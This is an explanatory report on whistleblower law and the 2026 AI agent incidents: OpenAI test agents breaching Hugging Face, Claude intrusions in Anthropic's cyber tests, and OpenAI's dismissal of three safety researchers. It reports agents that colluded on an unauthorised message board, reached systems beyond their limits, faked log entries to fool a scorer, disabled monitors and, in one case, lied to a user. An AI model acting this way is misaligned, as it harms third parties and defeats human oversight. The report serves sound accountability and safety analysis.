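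National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the Digital Omnibus cites delays in setting them up as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Reporting to a national authority can also add a step. If the authority asks the AI Office to act on a system that only the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will, so the authority may have to give its informant feedback a month before it has an answer.

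### Uneven law and dangers that breach no rule

Because the Directive sets only a minimum, protection varies between countries. Each member state decides whether companies and national authorities must follow up anonymous reports, how severely to punish retaliation, and what a court can order before a case is decided. The AI Office's tool reduces some of this variation because it accepts anonymous reports from every country. The Directive also protects people throughout the Union who report anonymously and are later identified. But national courts will still decide, under national law, whether someone dismissed for reporting gets their job back.

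Reports must concern a breach of EU law, which may discourage people who are not lawyers. To be protected, however, a person only needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Reports can cover reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and acts that defeat the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it. An honest mistake does not remove protection, though member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. An employee still has to know roughly what the AI Act requires, and few engineers will have read it, but the AI Office offers advice on whether its channel is the right one.

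It is harder to protect an employee who reports a danger that breaches no rule. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, according to the text in ETO AGORA. A laboratory that catches an unreleased model evading its monitoring and keeps training it may therefore not have broken any rule. The tool's invitation is broad enough for an employee to report this, and the AI Office might find the report very useful. But the Directive does not cover a report just because the office is willing to read it, so the employee could lose their job and have no remedy under the Directive.

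This objection has a fairly good answer for models already on the market. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, which the Commission says include cyberattacks and loss of control. An employee who thinks the company is ignoring such a risk can often report this as a suspected breach of that duty. The cyberattack model in Bullock and Arnold's example falls below California's damage threshold but might well qualify under the EU rules.

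The European Union's protection for evaluators is weaker while only a company's staff use a model. California's rule can protect an evaluator during that period because it requires neither a release nor a breach of law. An evaluator in Dublin who knew that the company planned to release a model without adequate safeguards could argue that a breach was very likely to occur, but that argument would be difficult to make about a model the company meant to keep for its own research.

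## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it four days before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own. More than six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Anthropic later searched its own test records and found three break-ins that it had missed, the earliest from April. No employee report is known to have exposed any of these incidents.

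### The attack as Hugging Face saw it

The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system ran from start to finish. The system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's own detection software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the break-in.

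Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial frontier models for this work, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers. The company also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It could describe in some detail what the agents had done, but did not know which model powered them or who was running it.

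On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but staff still did not connect it with the attack, according to the company's technical report of 26 August. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

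OpenAI told Hugging Face of the likely connection that day and made it public on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. It was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alarm of 19 July fits that description, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The announcement also attributed part of the attack to a "pre-release model". A week later, OpenAI described this model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and said that no model planned for upcoming release had helped exploit Hugging Face. According to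 the August report, a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement about upcoming releases, which covered only the attack on Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

The behaviour began in training. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it, in a store of software packages that OpenAI runs for its models. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI says an internal team observed both kinds of behaviour around that time.

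On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The on-call responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the store as an improvised message board. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. They took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, and the next day they told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

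OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The team in May and the 27 June responders had seen it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

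OpenAI gives two main reasons for the delay. The agents' behaviour did not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and specialists from several teams were sometimes needed to recognise it. OpenAI had also focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on staff who used models for coding, and monitored research runs less. It says that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI also says it used what it learned from this investigation to improve the monitors, so detecting the same incident is a fairly easy test.

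OpenAI does not say whom the team in May told. Under its reporting policy, a remark to a team lead would have been enough. Perhaps the internal channel failed because the team made such a remark and nobody forwarded it. The team may also have thought the notes were a harmless oddity and never used the channel.

On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new procedure, responders to a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also specifying which behaviours staff must escalate and who may decide to halt a run.

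### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident before its own investigation had finished. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on its premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

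The investigators received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. During the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated from the results that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

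In the first public count, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also revised OpenAI's July explanation that the models were looking for test solutions. The transcripts suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many knew that the attack went beyond their assigned task.

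The investigators found that agents had faked entries in the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes they found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer rather than people. Still, a company that looks for dangerous behaviour in its logs relies on records of this kind.

OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack,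 to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its decisions about drafting and redaction.

The events of May and OpenAI's handling of the warnings were both outside the scope of METR's investigation, so no independent investigator has established what the May team did with its observation. METR reports that several OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had already described this at a security conference, so the researchers revealed no secret. Still, evaluators can evidently publish what a laboratory's staff tell them when the company permits it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked with the evaluators.

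According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation would need to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies address the cause, work that could take weeks or months. METR thinks narrower inquiries can give the public basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day.

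In each incident, Claude had entered the systems of a real organisation while working on a hacking exercise. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environment. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

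Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The public registry had automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic. Hugging Face caught a much larger attack, but it is a technology company with AI-assisted detection. Smaller or less well-equipped victims may never discover that an AI agent entered their systems.

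Anthropic says the delay happened because neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection. It accepts that monitoring the logs as the tests ran, or reading them more thoroughly afterwards, would have helped. In a later assessment, Anthropic adds that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The evidence had been in the company's records since April, and finding it took about a day once someone searched.

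The search also shows a benefit of public disclosure over confidential reporting. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and a regulator, Anthropic might have had no reason to search when it did.

### Incidents that reached the public by other routes

An evaluator can also be the first to report an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Because the institute ran the test itself, it did not need a company or an employee to tell it what had happened.

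Other incidents in 2026 involved an Australian Medicare portal, a German-language website and US government sites. An agent gained access to the Medicare portal on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites.

Journalists also played a part, since Google confirmed an incident only after a press report. In the Hugging Face case, the press drew attention to the missed warnings but had learned of them from OpenAI's own report.

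### Dates and delays

The first table sets out who knew what, and when. A dash means that there is no firm date or account to enter.

| Incident | Date of event | First to notice | Developer knew | Affected party or authority told | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised messages and internet use in training | From 12 May | An OpenAI team, late May | Late May | — | OpenAI's conference talk, then its report of 26 August |
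| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself; OpenAI told it of the link on 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, in a log review | 24 July | 27 July (two of three organisations reached) | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | — | UK AI Security Institute | — | — | The institute, 4 August |
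| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | — | — | 10 September | — |

The second table shows the delays calculated from documented dates. OpenAI says the first sighting was "around" 26 May, so that delay is approximate. Anthropic gives only the month, April, so that delay is shown as a range.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees the message board | Response of 5 July, whose leaders did not know of it | About 40 days |
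| OpenAI's alarm of 27 June | Start of the attack on Hugging Face | 14 days |
| Start of the attack | OpenAI recognises its role | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI's announcement | 5 days |
| OpenAI recognises its role | OpenAI's announcement | 1 day |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | Anthropic finds it | 85 to 114 days |
| Anthropic finds the incidents | It notifies the organisations | 3 days |
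| Anthropic finds the incidents | It tells the public | 6 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | Australian government told | 84 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic moved fairly quickly once they had recognised an intrusion. Nearly all the delay came before then. At OpenAI, staff had seen warning signs that did not reach the people who needed them. At Anthropic, as far as anyone outside can tell, nobody had looked, so a better hotline would not have helped. The 84 days in the Medicare case are harder to interpret, because they do not show how long the developer had known before the government found out.

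The delay is also longer if measured to the full account rather than the first notice. OpenAI published its technical report, which described the missed warnings, 36 days after its announcement. The company said it wanted to finish its investigation first. That is a reasonable ground for withholding technical details, but OpenAI could have disclosed that a team had seen the message board in May as soon as it had confirmed this.

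### What legislators objected to

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, sent Anthropic questions on 10 August, and the company replied on 24 August. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He complained that Anthropic had not released its logs. He also complained that it had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year, or whether it had told any government body.

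Casar also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems "would ever have caught these incidents on their own". Anthropic had described its review as proactive, and it did find the incidents before any of the victims complained. But the review began only after a competitor's disclosure, so his criticism is hard to answer. He asked for full responses by 15 September, though an individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, as a committee can by issuing a subpoena.

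Two other members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would make large developers report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, or a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but only if they happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three incidents all began in structured tests, so the companies could have argued that they had nothing to report. The draft is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the two companies involved knew of the Hugging Face attack, which may explain the gap. Congress could close it by requiring a report whenever a test reaches a real system that belongs to someone else.

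If the attack counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to the state. It is unclear whether it counted, and the public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

### Why no employee report is visible

No employee is known to have reported the Hugging Face attack, the earlier behaviour in OpenAI's training runs or Anthropic's incidents to an authority or a journalist before the companies disclosed them. The OpenAI team of late May came closest to being an inside witness, and the public knows about it only because OpenAI mentioned it. Some staff at AI companies resigned after the incidents became public.

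Someone may still have made a report that never became public. California's attorney general, the European AI Office and the two companies do not appear to have published counts of the reports they receive. Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen anything unusual before 23 July, and whether anyone had warned the company of such an incident. He says the August reply did not fully answer either question.

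An employee who understood the danger in May would also have had little legal protection for reporting it outside the company. Agents were leaving each other notes on a message board and had reached off-limits websites, but nobody had yet been harmed. Few employees would have claimed that the message board met SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a colleague in Dublin could hardly have alleged a breach of European law, because the research model was not on the market. The employee's best option was to report the danger within OpenAI, where responders looked at the same message board on 27 June and let the test continue.

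## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, five weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say it punished them for pressing safety concerns and for working with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, so much of the dispute rests on the two sides' conflicting accounts.

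### The leak inquiry

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research. Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face inquiry and was trying to broker an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on that subject before joining OpenAI, and Wang was a co-author. According to the researchers' letter, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up.

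On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but hid more of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of the leak.

The Wall Street Journal described what followed in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In September, security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had helped METR read the agents' logs. Some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held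 at the same hour. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three researchers also deny being its source, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports.

### What each side says

On 8 October the researchers published a letter. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists its addressees as OpenAI's board members, the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers asked the company to bring in outside auditors, as it had promised, to preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. Reinstatement was not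 among the letter's three recommendations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. In their reply, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), they said the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also endorsed the letter's point about monitorability and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

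| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | For safety advocacy or contact with outside groups; the stated reasons are a pretext | For breaking policies on sensitive information, more than once | Disputed |
| Did they share confidential information outside the company? | Never | They "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" | Disputed; no evidence is public |
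| Did the company allow the contact with Greenblatt? | Yes: Korbak's job required it, and Balesni had permission | Signal was not an approved channel | The contact with METR is documented; its limits are disputed |
| Did disappearing messages play a part? | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited them | Using Signal was not the sole reason | Largely agreed |
| Did Wang open an executive's email? | Once by mistake in September, and she reported it immediately | The access itself was not the problem | Access agreed; its role in her dismissal unclear |
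| Did they receive reasons in writing? | No | No answer in its published reply | Claimed |

In a post on 8 October, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He later told the Journal, for its investigation, that the company had objected to "unsanctioned channels". The two accounts are compatible, but someone who read only the post would not have learned about Signal and might have concluded that OpenAI objected to his talking to METR at all.

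OpenAI's account has a larger gap. Wang says the company told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work and had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access was not a problem. If so, the company must have had another reason or objected to something Wang did with what she read. She says she shared none of it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI said the mishandling of information went beyond the work with an outside evaluator but did not specify how.

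The disappearing messages make both accounts harder to check. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and a researcher might reasonably not want years of conversations kept on a phone. But the setting also deletes messages that could show Korbak kept the company's secrets, and OpenAI may suspect a leak without being able to prove what anyone wrote.

### Why the researchers cared about monitorability

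A reasoning model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next piece of text, so on a long problem it writes down intermediate results and reads them back. People can read them too. Engineers can build a model that passes more of these results forward as lists of numbers. This may let it reason for longer or more efficiently, but nobody can read the numbers as they would a sentence. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the feature at issue in the Astra leak "opaque recurrence".

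In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI discussion channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

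The Hugging Face inquiry had just shown how useful it is to read a model's reasoning. Investigators could see from the agents' commands that the agents had broken into a company, and their reasoning also let METR learn what they were trying to do and whether they recognised that they had gone too far. Without readable reasoning, some of this might still have been found in the agents' messages to one another, but an agent working alone might leave only its commands. The Hans India also reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, so anyone who read only its answer would have been misled.

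Less readable model reasoning affects every reporting route, because employees can only report events that someone has noticed. In the invented example given earlier for the internal channel, about 9% of dangerous events reached an outside body that could verify them. If staff noticed only 30% of events instead of 90%, that share would fall to about 2.9%. If the loss of readable logs also halved the chance of verification, the share would fall to about 1.4%, and better legal protection for employees would do little to raise it.

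Agents that faked entries in their own logs had shown that written reasoning is an imperfect record. But the main argument for giving it up is performance, and a company that keeps it may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI's leaders accept that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment", and to arrange one, someone at OpenAI had to talk to people outside the company.

### Talking to an evaluator

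An employee's conversation with a third-party evaluator such as METR differs from an internal report because the information leaves the company, although the company permits this and management may have arranged the conversation. It differs from a report to an authority because METR cannot order a company to do anything. It also differs from public disclosure because the evaluator has promised to keep the company's secrets, and the company can usually remove them from whatever the evaluator publishes.

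The limits of that permission can be hard to find. Greenblatt was contracted to investigate one incident, but he was also an outside critic who had publicly urged an investigation and was campaigning against opaque designs. Korbak could discuss the agents' logs with him as part of the job, but explaining why a new model wrote down less of its reasoning might involve discussing its architecture, one of the company's most closely guarded secrets. Korbak used both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, so Greenblatt could be an authorised contact on one but, in OpenAI's view, not on the other.

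Suppose an evaluator asks a researcher why the company's monitors missed an attack. The true reason is that a change in the model's design had stopped it from writing out the steps the monitors looked for. The researcher can say so and risk being dismissed, or can cite only "technical reasons" and leave the evaluator with nothing to investigate.

A written rule would help, but it would not remove the conflict. According to the Journal's article, Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. Anthropic's employees therefore know what they cannot share. But the exception covers the design changes that might make a model unmonitorable, so an employee may be unable to explain the most serious concern. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the dismissed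 researchers' request that OpenAI also set out clear rules "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

### What the law would protect

Assuming the three worked in California, state law would not protect their conversations with METR as such, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers reports to a private evaluator. Both cover reports to federal agencies, so saying the same things to a government tester could be protected.

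The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still a bill, so the researchers could not rely on it. Even if Congress passed it, a private evaluator would not fit well among the recipients to whom it protects disclosures. A lawyer might argue that an evaluator the company has asked to investigate counts as someone inside the company who can deal with the problem, but this argument is weaker the more independent the evaluator is.

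The researchers would do better to rely on what they told their managers. The table shows how the three laws apply to four kinds of statement, with the federal column filled in as if the bill had passed.

| What the employee does | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a private evaluator about a danger | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Tells a manager that a future design would be hard to monitor | Probably too general | Not without a suspected breach of law | Probably too general |
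| Tells a manager that a particular model has evaded control and could cause mass casualties | Protected for safety staff | Only with a suspected breach of law | Probably protected, if the company failed to respond properly |
| Tells a manager that the company broke its published safety framework | Protected for safety staff | Protected | Only if this also left a serious danger unaddressed |

Korbak says he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. As a safety researcher who had helped investigate an attack, he was probably a covered employee under SB 53. But the law concerns specific and substantial dangers of catastrophic harm. Such harm is harder to prevent if nobody can monitor the model, but OpenAI could argue that he had described a condition in which a danger might arise rather than the danger itself. His complaint that METR would get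 too little access fits the definition less well. That complaint might help him under section 1102.5 if he had reason to believe that OpenAI would misstate the evaluators' role in a summary it was legally required to publish.

Any of the three who could identify a protected warning would have to show under SB 53 that it more likely than not contributed to their dismissal. Useful evidence would include dated messages to managers, signs that whoever made the decision had read them, and examples of colleagues who had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs.

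OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A general reference to trust would hardly be enough. The company would have to produce its policy, show what each person did, and explain why a warning was insufficient, particularly after promising to be "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". It may have that evidence, and a court could examine it without the company publishing it, which would answer OpenAI's objection to discussing employment matters in public.

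### The evaluator contracts

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to withdraw from outside evaluation, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. Their access, however, is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had endorsed on 12 September.

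Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages.

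An employee on the list is in a better position than Korbak was, because the company has plainly authorised the conversation. The programme is a poor way for anyone else to report a danger, because the company will learn who came forward. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that such programmes have no established standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

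Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce's staff will examine OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

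But the full version of Transluce's report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also raise disagreements about its working conditions with the committee. Under OpenAI's reporting policy, managers and the compliance team can decide that a safety concern need not go to the committee. An assessor who learns about such a concern within the scope of the pilot can include it in the report to the committee. The public would still not hear about the concern if it involved an internal model.

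Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that such control by OpenAI makes the assessments less than independent. The magazine is not a neutral observer, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions it cites come mostly from the evaluators' descriptions of their contracts. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives OpenAI more credit for choosing capable partners when no law required it to, but agrees that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

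### Lawmakers and advocates respond

On the day the first reports appeared, Greg Casar said OpenAI looked to be "firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*). On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to an oversight body.

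The lawmakers' letter also alleges, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, but it fits OpenAI's later admission that it had monitored research runs less than coding work. If it is accurate, executives with the power to act on the warning rejected it. The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's 31 August reply to Casar did not mention the warning.

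Democrats could not subpoena the answers while they were in the minority, but a House committee could do so from January 2027, when they control the chamber. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. That suit might reveal internal warnings even if it is unrelated to the dismissals.

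Advocates for whistleblowers saw hypocrisy in the dismissals. Koch and two co-authors (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, published in Fortune, that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after its president signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included a commitment to outside evaluation. Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers to speak out, and their article argues for one side. The timing is suggestive but proves little about motive, because OpenAI had examined the researchers' phones about a week earlier. They also write that OpenAI dismissed people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators, but leave out its claim that the misconduct went further.

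### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

The dismissed researchers say their firing frightened other employees. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had told him they were scared to speak to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. Wang said she worried that employees would be too frightened to tell the auditors "what's really going on". The colleagues are unnamed and the people quoting them are in a dispute with the company, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's current staff had not commented on the case. They may have been afraid, lacked the facts, or thought the company was right.

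OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that critical debates about safety happen there every day. Even if that is true, the dismissals could still discourage employees from contacting outsiders. Employees who know only that Korbak's dismissal involved "trust" and contact with METR may decide to avoid METR, whereas if they knew that OpenAI had dismissed him for sending a particular secret to an outsider, they could avoid doing the same. The phone checks could have a similar effect on employees who have written to a lawyer or a regulator, since a search for one contact may reveal another. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping the details private, but it could publish clear rules on outside contact without discussing the three researchers.

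An anonymous survey would be better evidence than either side's impressions, especially if another laboratory asked the same questions. Suppose the share of researchers willing to raise a concern with an evaluator fell from 70% to 50% at OpenAI between September and December, and from 70% to 65% at a competitor. The extra fall of 15 percentage points would suggest a problem particular to OpenAI, though it might come from the restrictive contracts as well as the dismissals. A survey that began after October would have no figure from before the dismissals.

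Counts of internal reports are harder to interpret. They might fall because staff are afraid or because OpenAI has paused work on its most capable models, and they might rise because the publicity has made everyone more alert. Apollo could collect more direct evidence by recording how many employees on the approved list decline an interview, and how many others approach its team but withdraw when they learn that OpenAI must be told.

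## Resignations, open letters and anonymous press accounts in 2026

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had discussed their work privately with outsiders. Many other AI company employees spoke publicly that year. Two researchers explained their resignations in February, more than 1,300 employees signed an open letter in July, and a resignation from Anthropic reached a huge audience in September. In November, more than two dozen anonymous sources described unreleased models to a journalist. These statements drew far more attention than any internal report, but they gave oversight bodies little to check.

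Officials can check some employee claims more easily than others. If an employee puts the chance of human extinction at 10%, an official can ask for the reasoning, but no record will confirm the number. If an employee claims that the company skipped a test, the official can ask for the test report. If an employee claims that a particular model lied about what it had done, the official can demand the log and perhaps repeat the test.

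### Two resignations in February

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his farewell letter, in which he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not explain why he was leaving, though Axios' *AI+* (2026) mentions that he wanted to write poetry. His remark about values seems to refer to something the company did, but he named no decision, date or model, so a legislator who wanted to investigate would have had to ask him what he meant.

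Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her resignation the same week in an essay for The New York Times. She objected to the company's tests of advertising in ChatGPT because people had confided in the chatbot and advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had told it. Her concern was much easier to check, since a consumer protection agency could ask OpenAI how it selects the advertisements. But OpenAI had already announced the advertising, and her objection did not concern dangerous behaviour by a model.

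On 12 February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) observed that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

### The July letter

Employees of several frontier laboratories, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier". They called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

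A text signed by 1,300 people is unlikely to contain one person's test result. Some signatories added their own statements. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". This is a claim about conduct, but he gave no specific examples.

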